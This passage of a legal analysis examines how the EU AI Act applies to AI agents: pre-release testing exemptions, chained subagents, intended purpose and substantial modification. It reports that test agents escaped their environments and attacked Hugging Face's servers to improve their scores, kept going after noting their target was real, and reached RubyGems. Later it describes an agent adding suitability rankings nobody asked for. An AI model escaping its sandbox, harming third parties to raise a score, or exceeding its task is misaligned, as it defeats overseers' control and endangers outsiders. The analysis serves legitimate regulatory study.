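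It also means that the Act would never apply to a model that its developer abandons. The worse a model behaves in testing, the more likely the developer is to shelve it, so the most alarming incidents would tend to fall outside the Act. OpenAI's prototype is an example. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction on a model by saying that it has shut that model down and is now using another.

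The testing exemption probably does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, so it matters which model took which actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for Sol's worldwide launch, is dated 9 July, and METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July. Sol was therefore very probably on the market by then, and Article 2(8) exempts only testing that comes before release. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards, which no customer could get, but under the Commission's single-lifecycle rule, which Orrick describes, that version was still Sol. The same reasoning applies to any run of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 that came after that model's release in the EU.

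The Commission's case is fairly strong for released models and weak for pure research prototypes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, and Pandit suggests checking whether they kept its commitments, which include reporting serious incidents and reassessing risks after them. The Commission seems to treat reporting as compulsory in at least one case. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after models left a test environment in May and reached RubyGems, a public library of software.

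### When a test reaches a real company's system

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face's servers took place in real-world conditions, but whether it was *testing* depends on how "testing in real-world conditions" is defined.

The agents acted outside the simulated environment, so they met that element of a real-world test, but the other elements are mostly not met. OpenAI was measuring the greatest harm the models could do with safeguards reduced, which is not the intended purpose of a general assistant, and it was not gathering data to show that a system conformed to the Act. On a strict reading, an agent that breaks out of a test has not begun a real-world test, and the exemption still applies.

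An AI agent that acts outside its test environment before release can be compared to a prototype car that breaks through the fence of a closed test track and hits a van parked on a public road. The car was on the road, but nobody would say that the company was road-testing it. Other laws deal with the damage to the van.

The comparison is imperfect because the car stopped being part of the test when it left the track, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were still working on the test. According to METR, they were there to learn how to get a better score. A regulator could therefore argue that the test had moved onto a third party's servers. The purpose of the exemption supports this argument, since pre-release testing needs less regulation mainly because it does not expose outsiders. It is also strange that the strict reading requires an approved plan from a company that tries out a hiring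 tool on consenting applicants, but exempts a company whose agents attack strangers. Even so, a court would have to stretch the definition to avoid this result, because it was written for planned trials and a company cannot submit a plan for an accident.

None of the three developers intended its agents to reach real companies. Whether that matters depends on which duty is at issue.

The developer's intention matters a great deal in deciding whether a model has been released. Placing a model on the market and putting a system into service both involve supplying it, and a developer who loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. Intention also matters for real-world testing, because the definition refers to the test's purpose.

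A developer's intention should make no difference to its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission lists loss of control over the model among the systemic risks, and developers almost never intend to lose control, so a duty limited to intended losses would almost never apply. Developers should instead be judged on what they did to prevent the loss. Gori raises the same issue about the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, and asks whether saying so is enough. Relevant evidence might include whether the developer checked the internet connections before the tests and watched the logs as they ran, steps that Anthropic concedes in its own review could have prevented its incidents or revealed them sooner.

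The agents' reasoning has no direct legal effect, because an agent is not a person whose knowledge the law can assess. It is still useful evidence, since if an agent writes that its target is real and carries on, a developer with a working monitor could have stopped it at that point.

### The Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and that the unit doing this work has 36 people.

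By late September the Commission had sent providers its first formal requests for information, which covered security, outside testing, monitoring after release, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

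In the latest report, dated 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg story that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory relies on the lifecycle argument, so it should work better for Sol than for the prototype.

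Timing may be a further obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google date their incidents to before 2 August. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the Commission's power to fine began only on that date, so a company could argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, and its case does not require proof that a model was placed on the EU market.

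### Comparison platforms, A/B tests and private previews

Break-ins are rare, but developers often let outsiders try unfinished models. CERRE describes three common ways they do this. It warns that treating all three as releases would burden developers heavily, but that a very generous exemption would undermine the Act.

On public comparison platforms such as LMArena, visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Many developers put new models there before selling them. Visitors pay nothing, but free supply can still count as supply in the course of a business. The argument for exempting this access as testing is that the platform exists to evaluate models, and visitors get a few answers rather than a product to rely on. California's SB 53 expressly excludes access that is mainly for evaluation. The AI Act has no such provision, but it would be sensible to read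 Article 2(8) the same way. The argument is weaker if a developer leaves a model on a platform for months and people begin to use it for their everyday work.

In an A/B test, a company sends some users of a live product, who may have opted in, to a new version and compares the results. If the company made the old and new models from the same pre-training run, the Commission would regard them as one model, already on the market. The test would then not be a new release, but it would also fall outside Article 2(8), which exempts only testing before release. The consequences are more serious for a high-risk system, such as a recruitment service that ranks half its real applicants with an untested version. Article 60 was written for roughly that situation.

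A provider can sometimes avoid Article 60 by classifying its own tool as not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this for a recruitment tool that, for instance, only does preparatory work for a human decision. CERRE points out that neither Article 60 nor the rule on substantial modification then applies to tests of the tool. The supervisory authority can overrule the classification, but until it does, the provider can rely on its own assessment to test the tool outside these rules.

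A private preview gives selected business customers early access. Of the three, it is the closest to an ordinary release, because the customer has a contract and may use the model for real work. A preview is easier to classify as testing if customers are limited to evaluating the model than if, for example, a bank already uses it to answer clients.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced a preview of this kind, with general release to follow in the coming weeks. METR dates the first test runs behind the Hugging Face attack to 7 July, two days before the date on Sol's system card. If only the general launch counts as placing on the market, those runs began as exempt testing, and Sol lost the exemption before they ended. If the preview counts, and it included customers in the EU, Sol was probably on the market before the runs began, and the exemption never covered them.

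## One AI system or several: chained models and subagents

The hiring agent uses another company's model to rank applicants in step 3 and starts three subagents in step 4. To apply the AI Act, we first need to know how many AI systems this involves. If each subagent is a separate system, each may need its own provider and, if it is high-risk, its own conformity assessment. If the agent, the outside model and the subagents form one system, a single provider is responsible for all of it.

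Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers outputs from its input. The subagent that checks references fits this definition, as does the main agent, and so do the main agent and its subagents taken together. The definition therefore distinguishes AI systems from other things but leaves open whether an agent and its subagents are one system or several.

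Under the definition, the spreadsheet tool in step 1 is not an AI system if it only follows fixed rules, because it infers nothing, but it can still be part of an AI system.

### The Commission's draft rule on combined systems

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, partly answer this question. Paragraph 75 treats several AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single system for high-risk classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". Otherwise a developer could avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. The same principle covers agents "that coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

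The rule matters mainly because Article 6(3) lets a provider classify its own system as not high-risk. This exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improving finished human work, detecting patterns in past decisions, and preparatory work. A part that would qualify on its own loses the exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and its output does not feed into anything that materially influences an individual case. A component is outside the high-risk category altogether if it is separable, is put into service independently, and contributes nothing to a high-risk purpose. The draft does not explain "genuinely separable". Engineers can run almost any two programs separately, so the phrase must require more than technical separability. In practice,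 the more useful test is probably whether a part's output feeds into the decision.

Paragraph 90 is hard to reconcile with this. It denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not that system influences a decision. Read literally, it would deny the exemption to an appointment scheduler merely because an agent uses it. It refers back to paragraph 72, which is about something else, and the Commission seems to have meant paragraph 75. If so, the conditions in paragraph 75 apply here too, but the final text should make that clear.

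The guidelines will not be binding, even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final text by early December, so the wording may still change.

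### The ranking and the three subagents

Whether the office agent has recruitment among its intended purposes depends on how the software company describes it. Suppose for now that it does.

The ranking in step 3 is then high-risk. Annex III covers systems for evaluating job candidates, and the European Commission interprets "evaluate" broadly to include a ranking that appreciably influences the choice, even if a recruiter can override it. The manager's final say therefore makes no difference. The exemption does not apply, because a system in a listed field that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, which includes scoring people's suitability from their CVs.

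The ranking vendor may offer only a general service that sorts whatever text it receives. The agent selects the CVs, writes the request and turns the result into the shortlist that the manager sees. The agent and the outside model therefore jointly produce the shortlist, which influences who gets an interview. Under paragraph 75, they are one high-risk system.

The subagents are harder to place. The draft includes examples close to each of them:

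| Subagent's task | Closest examples in the draft | Position alongside the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Check references | Confirming a professional registration is exempt; a background check that produces risk scores is high-risk | Part of the high-risk system if its findings affect the shortlist |
| Draft letters | Acknowledging an application is exempt | Probably separable if the letters only report decisions |
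| Arrange interviews | Scheduling by availability is exempt | Probably separable unless it affects who gets an interview |

If the reference checker worked alone, whether it was high-risk would depend on what it reported. If it reports only that a former employer confirmed the dates of employment, it resembles the draft's tool for checking a lawyer's bar membership, which returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". If it grades how warmly the employer spoke, it is closer to the background check, whose risk categories can lead recruiters to drop applicants before reading their files. Once the main agent uses the references to adjust applicants' rankings, the subagent is part of the high-risk system, whichever kind of report it produces.

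There is a stronger case for treating the interview scheduler as a separate system, because assigning time slots doesn't require judging applicants' merit. But suppose twelve people are shortlisted for eight slots, and the scheduler fills them in the order people reply. The last four to reply get no interview, so the scheduler has in effect selected candidates, even though its task description still reads "arrange interviews".

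Paragraph 75 prevents developers from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a system into exempt parts. Suppose a developer divides CV screening among several subagents. One converts the CVs into a table, another adds up each applicant's months of forklift experience, and a third marks missing certificates. The main agent then sorts the table. Organising CVs in a searchable database is exempt on its own under the draft, and the developer could present the other tasks as narrow and procedural too. But the manager still receives a ranked list, so the parts count as one high-risk system. This is useful even when nobody is trying to evade the law, because agents routinely divide up work.

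Aggregation also weakens the argument that starting a subagent is a release, because that argument treated the subagent as a separate system. If the subagent is part of a larger system that the software company has already released, then starting it happens within that system. Paragraph 75 does not require the parts to share a model or a vendor, so the subagent that runs on a different model can still be part of the system. This is a second reason to think step 4 is not a release, though it goes a little further than the draft, which combines the parts only "for the purpose of high-risk classification".

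### Classification without reassessment

These European Commission guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission plans others on how to comply. This narrow scope is a serious limit for agents because a system's classification depends on its purpose, which can stay the same while its components change. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants with one vendor's model on Monday and another's on Tuesday. It is a high-risk recruitment system on both days, but its error rate and its treatment of older applicants may be very different.

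Whether Tuesday's version needs a new assessment depends on the rules for substantial modification, which apply to a change to "an AI system". Replacing the outside model changes the system if the agent and the model count as one. If they are two systems that exchange text, neither has changed, because the agent runs the same code as before and the second vendor's other customers were already using its model. A provider might prefer to count one system when it argues that subagents are not releases and two when a regulator asks for a new assessment, and nothing in the draft prevents it from doing so.

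The system boundary used for classification probably also applies to the conformity assessment. The Act requires an assessment of the high-risk system, which seems to mean the same system that the provider classified as high-risk. If a provider relies on paragraph 75 for its subagents, its assessment would therefore also have to cover the outside ranking model.

Timing is also a problem. Under the draft, the provider examines the intended use before release, and a high-risk system must meet the requirements at that point. Paragraph 75 refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which implies that someone has combined them by then. This works for an agent that always calls the same named ranking service. But if the hiring agent found the ranking model while running, the combination did not exist when the software company did its assessment.

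A regulator could still rely on paragraph 75, which mentions the overall system's "configuration and functioning", since "functioning" can reasonably include what the system does in use. For agents, however, the linked actions must serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. If the software company sold the agent for recruitment, the actions meet that condition even though nobody planned on this ranking model. If the company excluded recruitment, the combination may have no intended purpose.

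### Who answers for a combination nobody designed

Three companies contributed to the ranking, but none of them decided to build this particular system. The vendor ran a general service and did not know that the agent would call it. The logistics firm supplied the CVs and the request, and the software company supplied the agent that combined these parts.

Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the logistics firm bought an agent sold for recruitment, a manager who asks it to find a recruit is unlikely to have done any of these. CERRE finds it "not obvious" how to divide responsibility between the providers of the components and the operator who orchestrates them. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines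 on Article 25. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, may also take up the subject. Its members discussed AI agents as a possible area of work at their meeting on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

If the software company sold the agent for recruitment, it is the best candidate because it is already the provider of a high-risk system and chose to let the agent select other models to work with. It is also best placed to reduce the risk. It could restrict the agent to ranking models it has tested, or test the agent with a wide range of models and publish the worst results. The logistics firm usually lacks the means to do this, and the vendor cannot see what happens to its rankings.

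The software company would have to vouch for a model it has never seen, but it can restrict what the agent may call if it finds this unacceptable. The case for holding the company responsible is much weaker if it clearly excluded recruitment, because then it did not release a recruitment system. Responsibility then depends on whether the logistics firm changed the agent's purpose.

Under Article 25(4), as CERRE describes it, anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for use in a high-risk system must make a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For a ranking model, this might mean test results for different age groups, access for further testing and notice of updates.

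This suits companies that negotiate a contract before they connect their products, but the hiring agent can find a vendor, send the CVs and receive a ranking within seconds. Any contract is probably the vendor's standard terms, with the logistics firm as the customer. Article 25(4) calls for an agreement with the provider of the high-risk system, here the software company, which may never learn that the vendor was involved. An agreement signed afterwards could help with later rankings, but it would come too late for the assessment before release.

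The vendor is in an awkward position too, especially if its terms forbid use in recruitment. Under Article 25(2), a company that clearly rules out turning its system into a high-risk one does not have to cooperate with someone who does so anyway. CERRE points out that Article 25(4) has no such exception, so the vendor might still have to help, even though a company that serves many customers through an automated interface may be unable to monitor what they all do.

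Article 25(4) could still be useful if the agreements were in place before the agent chose a vendor. The software company might sign agreements with five ranking vendors and let the agent choose among them. Or vendors could publish standard terms that include the necessary documents, and the agent's software could be set to send CVs only to vendors that had done so. The agent could still choose in seconds, but only from vendors that someone had already vetted. It would help if the Commission explained in its guidelines on Article 25 whether terms that software accepts automatically count as a written agreement.

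### Four systems in a hospital

Even with every agreement in place, a change to one part can affect another in ways that neither supplier sees. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone, but the hospital's information system transfers results between them.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death within 30 days of surgery, or of major complications.
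- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff when their vital signs worsen. It alerts sooner for A's high-risk patients and later for the low-risk ones, to spare staff from constant alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimate that a patient will deteriorate.

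The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. Nobody changes System C, but its vendor validated it with the old risk ratings, and the same ratings now apply to different groups of patients.

Some invented figures show how this could go wrong. Suppose the old version of A wrongly rated many patients over 80 as high-risk. For high-risk patients, C alerts staff when breathing exceeds 22 breaths a minute. The new version correctly moves some of these patients to the low-risk group, where C alerts staff only above 26. C's vendor chose that looser limit when the low-risk group was mostly younger people, who tend to deteriorate more slowly. An 82-year-old breathing 24 times a minute would have triggered an alert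 before the update and now does not. System D may also receive a lower risk estimate and suggest freeing the bed.

Paragraph 75 does not help here because the Commission wrote it for the uses listed in Annex III, and medical devices come under Annex I. Even if it applied, it would establish only that a combination of four high-risk systems is itself high-risk. The patient needs a rule that makes someone recheck C when A changes. If the four count as separate systems, the Act's test for substantial modification does not require that recheck, because A's change was planned and C did not change.

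Treating the four as one system would deal with this better. The update to A would be a change to the whole, and A's own change plan would not have covered the update's effect on C. The hospital connected the systems, so it would probably be the provider of the whole. It would then be responsible for a conformity assessment of a product made from four vendors' systems, and it may know very little about them. Some hospitals would probably disconnect the systems instead, and patients would lose the benefit of more cautious dosing.

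Written agreements are more promising in the hospital example than in the hiring one. C's alerts depend on A's ratings, so C's vendor could argue that A is a component "used in" its high-risk system and ask A's vendor to give notice before any recalibration. C's vendor could then test C with the new ratings before the hospital installed the update. CERRE also points to Article 72, on monitoring systems after release. Monitoring could reveal that C's alerts for elderly patients had become less reliable, though perhaps only after some patients had been harmed.

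These measures all require somebody to know which systems are connected. The hospital could list its three connections: A to B, A to C, and C to D. But the hiring agent makes its connections during a task and may drop them minutes later. CERRE also finds that the Act contains little on how companies along the chain should tell each other about changes. Suppose the agent has a note in its memory that applicants with a score above 70 should be interviewed. The ranking vendor updates its model, and typical scores fall by five points. An applicant who would have scored 72 in May scores 67 in June and is not invited. The vendor could not have warned the software company, because it does not know that the company's agent uses its model.

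## Intended purpose: an agent that moves into a regulated task

If the software company sells its agent for recruitment, the ranking in step 3 is high-risk. But the company might sell the agent for general office work, with documents that neither list hiring as a use nor exclude it. The agent has then done a high-risk task, although nobody described it as a recruitment tool. Whether it is a high-risk system, and who its provider is, depends on whose description of its purpose counts and whether anyone has changed that purpose.

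### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. That use includes both the task and the setting in which the provider intends the system to work. The definition does not include a deployer's plans or the agent's behaviour.

A system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a use listed there. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a recruitment tool is high-risk before it has ranked anyone, but an agent whose intended purpose includes no listed use is not high-risk even if it has already ranked many applicants.

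Reasonably foreseeable misuse, defined in Article 3(13), is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. If a provider excludes hiring and a manager uploads CVs anyway, that is foreseeable misuse. Article 3(12) specifies that the provider's intention is the one that matters, which answers the objection in White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition of misuse leaves this open. But the definition may not cover an agent that begins to rank people without being told to, because no person is misusing the system and the agent is not necessarily interacting with another system.

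The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, but not providers of other systems, to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. If an exclusion keeps the office agent out of the high-risk category, the software company therefore has no duty under the Act to plan for managers who ignore the exclusion.

### Who changed the purpose

Article 25(1)(c) covers systems that acquire a high-risk purpose after release. The European Commission's *Article 25* states that a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" so that the system becomes high-risk. This can happen without any change to the code, as when a reseller advertises the office agent as a CV screener.

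The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but normally has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

The article is harder to apply to deployers. By definition, the provider sets the intended purpose, and the logistics firm cannot change the software company's brochures. A court could hold that any high-risk use modifies the purpose, so that a firm becomes a provider when one manager has a single CV scored. But the Act has a separate term for use outside the intended purpose, which suggests that modifying the purpose requires something more. A court could instead require the deployer to act somewhat like a provider, by deciding on a new use and setting up the system for it. That reading fits the word "modify" better, although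 it would favor firms that keep their hiring practices informal.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives an example involving Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Suppose Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot to filter job applications, but an employee at a customer company does so without telling management. A rejected applicant could discover this through a data protection request. If this misuse made the company a provider, it could be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the rule a "massive time bomb" for this reason.

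In the hiring example, the agent cannot hold legal duties. The software company did nothing after the sale, and Article 25(1)(c) applies only to other parties. The manager comes closest to changing the purpose, because filling a vacancy requires selecting someone. But the manager was doing the firm's work, so any new duties would fall on the firm as deployer.

That leaves the logistics firm or no one. One request from one manager is weak evidence that the firm gave the agent a new purpose. If its managers fill every vacancy this way and the firm knows it, the firm has adopted a recruitment tool, even if the licence describes it differently. The Act does not define the point between these two cases at which the purpose changes.

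### A purpose that nobody chose

In a CERRE paper, Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, considers Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to agents that drift into high-risk work without anyone deciding that they should. He adds that a general-purpose system has no initial conformity assessment to fix its purpose. A regulator can compare an assessed recruitment tool's present use with the purpose in its file, but may find no such purpose on file for a general office agent.

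Schnurr wants guidance to also cover gradual change, in which everyday habits lead a deployer's staff to rely on a general assistant for high-risk work. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The series that includes the paper had support or input from Microsoft, among others, though CERRE attributes the views to Schnurr alone. His cases are invented, so they are not evidence of how often agents actually drift into regulated work.

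Osmond and Jego (2026) also find in *Mind the Gap* that a fixed intended purpose suits agents badly, because an agent generates its own steps and the original developer cannot foresee them. The developer cannot predict the exact steps, but can still know that an agent told to fill a vacancy may compare applicants.

The same paper also makes an opposing argument. In response to the UK data protection regulator's concern that agents' purposes may be too wide, it argues that an agent's instructions and tool permissions strictly limit its purpose, and that if the agent reaches data it does not need, a developer failed to restrict its access. The paper is right to focus on design, and this weakens the claim that nobody is responsible for an emergent purpose. But permissions control what an agent can access better than they control what it does with that access, since an agent can use the same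 spreadsheet tool to sort pallets by weight or applicants by age.

### Paragraph 12 and the first release

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines avoids much of this problem by starting with the vendor's description of the system. If the vendor presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

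Under this rule, a general office agent sold without limits on its use was probably a high-risk recruitment system from its first sale. It could read CVs and compare people, and any vendor could foresee that offices would use it to hire. The manager who asked it to find a recruit did not change its purpose, which already included hiring. The software company was the provider all along and should have completed a conformity assessment before release.

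The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the draft as saying that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of the intended purpose. The draft's reference to foreseeable uses may seem to conflict with this reading, but the two are compatible if the vendor's limits determine which uses are intended. Hiring would then be misuse, however foreseeable, if the vendor has clearly and consistently excluded it, but would be part of the intended purpose if the vendor has sold the agent for everything.

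Some lawyers would dispute this. Before the draft appeared, Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance told a reporter, in an article carried by CEE Legal Matters, that a vendor could distinguish designing a system for a high-risk use from failing to prevent one. Article 3(12) supports that distinction, because it looks to the use the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions a use has not specified it. But a brochure that offers help with any office task does specify a use, even if a broad one. The Commission's reading is therefore stronger against vendors that advertise their agents for a broad range of tasks than against those that only describe what their agents can do. The draft does not bind the courts, so the point remains open.

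Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that have "not been classified as high-risk". If this refers to the vendor's own classification, a vendor that wrongly ignored paragraph 12 could pass its duties to the first customer that used the agent for hiring. The words should refer to the correct classification, so that the vendor remains responsible for its mistake.

### What it would cost

Paragraph 12 could make many assistants high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose vendors advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public decision-making, all of which relate to Annex III. A vendor that kept advertising all these uses would need to manage the risks and show sufficient accuracy for each one. Testing an assistant on warehouse applicants gives very little evidence of how well it grades exams or assesses borrowers.

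The vendor would also have little guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, reading a general agent's purpose broadly could keep the agent off the EU market until its developer can trace what it does.

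Most vendors would presumably prefer to exclude high-risk uses. Some had begun to do so in their licences by early 2025, and the lawyers quoted by CEE Legal Matters expected customers to compare products partly by what the vendor permits. The article raises the awkward case of a vendor that forbids CV screening generally but allows it for a few valuable clients. Those clients arguably have a different system with a different purpose, even though everyone runs the same code.

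An exclusion changes the legal position as soon as the vendor publishes it consistently, but it may not change what the agent does. Terms of service bind the customer, and the model may never receive them. The vendor can add a ban on hiring tasks to the agent's standing instructions, but the ban only works if the model identifies the task as hiring. A request to "sort these people by months on a forklift" could come from a manager planning next week's shifts or choosing whom to hire. Blocking every file that contains a work history would prevent the ranking, but it would also block a lot of ordinary office work.

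Paragraph 12 requires clear and coherent limits across the vendor's materials, but it does not expressly require the vendor to show that the agent respects them. Under Article 25(2), a vendor that clearly forbids high-risk changes owes the new provider no help, and CERRE asks whether the vendor should also need technical safeguards to make the ban effective. It would be sensible to expect the vendor to at least test whether the agent stays within the limits. For example, the software company could give its agent a few hundred ordinary requests that involve applicants and publish how often it scores or ranks them. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting more generally, with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, which would show the company where such tests are needed.

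### Summaries, unrequested rankings and contradictory advertising

Suppose the software company consistently excludes hiring from the agent's intended purpose, and staff at the logistics firm use the agent only to summarise CVs before ranking the applicants themselves. CERRE leaves this case open. Under the European Commission's draft, software that presents facts without weighing them may fall outside the high-risk use, but software that judges an applicant's suitability falls within it.

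A summary that lists an applicant's licences and 40 months of forklift work is therefore fairly safe. One that adds "changes jobs too often to be reliable" evaluates the applicant using personal data, which is profiling, so the Article 6(3) exemption doesn't apply. The same request can produce either kind of summary because the wording is left to the model. The firm could reduce the risk by having the agent fill in fixed fields, though an applicant can still miss out on an interview if the summary omits a valid licence.

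Schnurr's university example raises the same difficulty. Lecturers use an AI assistant to write sample solutions, then grade students' answers against them by hand. The assistant doesn't grade anyone, but an error in its solution could lower the mark of every student who answered correctly.

In a harder case, the manager asks the agent only to enter sixty applications in a spreadsheet, and the agent adds a suitability score and sorts the rows by it. The software company has excluded hiring, so paragraph 12 probably does not make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The manager asked for an exempt task, so the request did not change the purpose either. If the manager notices the scores and deletes them, it is hard to identify anyone who changed the purpose. Schnurr describes this situation, but neither the article nor the draft resolves it.

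If the manager invites the top eight instead, the firm has used the ranking, and the argument that it adopted a new purpose gains some force. That argument grows stronger each time the firm fills a vacancy from such a list. The result would still be hard on the firm, which would owe a conformity assessment for a product it did not build, while the software company's exclusion would free that company from having to hand over the documents. A vendor whose agent ranks people unasked has a weak claim to this protection, because the customer did not turn the system into a ranking tool.

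The case is clearer if the software company's terms forbid hiring but its advertising shows a manager with a ranked shortlist. Promotional material is evidence of purpose under Article 3(12), and under paragraph 12 a bare exclusion is expressly insufficient where the vendor's examples promote the forbidden use. The agent is therefore high-risk, and the software company is its provider. The logistics firm has not changed the agent's intended purpose by using it as advertised, even if it has broken its licence.

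The date of the advertisement matters too. Suppose the company consistently excluded hiring when the logistics firm bought its licence, and began the campaign six months later. Copies sold under the new campaign have a new intended purpose, even though the code is unchanged. The purpose of the firm's older copy is less certain, because the Act does not specify whether a vendor's later statements change the purpose of a system that a customer already has. If they do, an advertisement could make the office agent high-risk in every office that already uses it.

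## Substantial modification: when a changed agent must be assessed again

The AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. The general office agent has no earlier assessment to compare it with, so suppose instead that the software company sells a recruiting agent. The company carried out a conformity assessment for one purpose, ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, and its technical file lists the tools it tested, including the spreadsheet tool. The logistics firm licenses this agent, and a manager asks the agent to fill the vacancy.

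### What Article 3(23) requires

Under Article 3(23), as the European Commission publishes it, a substantial modification is:

- a change to an AI system,
- after the provider has placed it on the market or put it into service,
- which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment,
- and which either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose that the provider assessed.

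The definition does not specify who must make the change, so an agent's own action could qualify. It also sets no minimum size, so even replacing one number in a scoring formula may be a substantial modification. A large change, such as rewriting half the code, does not necessarily qualify.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the current deployer keeps using it and nobody distributes the modified version. This suits agents better than the rules on release do, because it doesn't depend on anyone supplying a system. Providers of recruitment systems carry out the assessment without an outside body, so in practice they are often also the first to judge whether a change was substantial.

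Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system counts as a new AI system. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas Article 3(23) applies only if compliance "is affected". The article prevails if the two conflict, so a provider could argue that a possible effect on compliance is not enough.

Under Article 25(1)(b), a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The original provider must help the new one. The exception for providers that forbid changing their system into a high-risk one makes little sense here, because the system is already high-risk. The 2026 amendments, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), did not change Articles 3(23), 25(1) or 43(4).

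### Older tests for changed products

The concept of substantial modification comes from general product law. As CERRE summarises the Blue Guide, a modified product is a new product if (1) the modification alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, (2) the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, and (3) someone makes the product available or puts it into service. If a software update doubles the top speed of an electric drill that the manufacturer tested only at the lower speed, the updated drill is probably a new product, while an update that stops the battery light from flickering is maintenance.

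Nannini and colleagues point out that this test was designed for separate updates, whereas an agent's behaviour may shift gradually as it accumulates memory and uses tools in new ways. This makes it unclear when the modification happened, or whether anyone has made the product available again. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. Article 43(4) removes part of the problem because it applies even when the same deployer keeps using the same copy, but it does not help a regulator decide when a gradual change became substantial.

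The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as CERRE describes it, the test is whether a software update opens new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The final guidance also covers substantial modification, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the final guidance in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) because it lowers the risk that routine security fixes will bring disproportionate compliance work.

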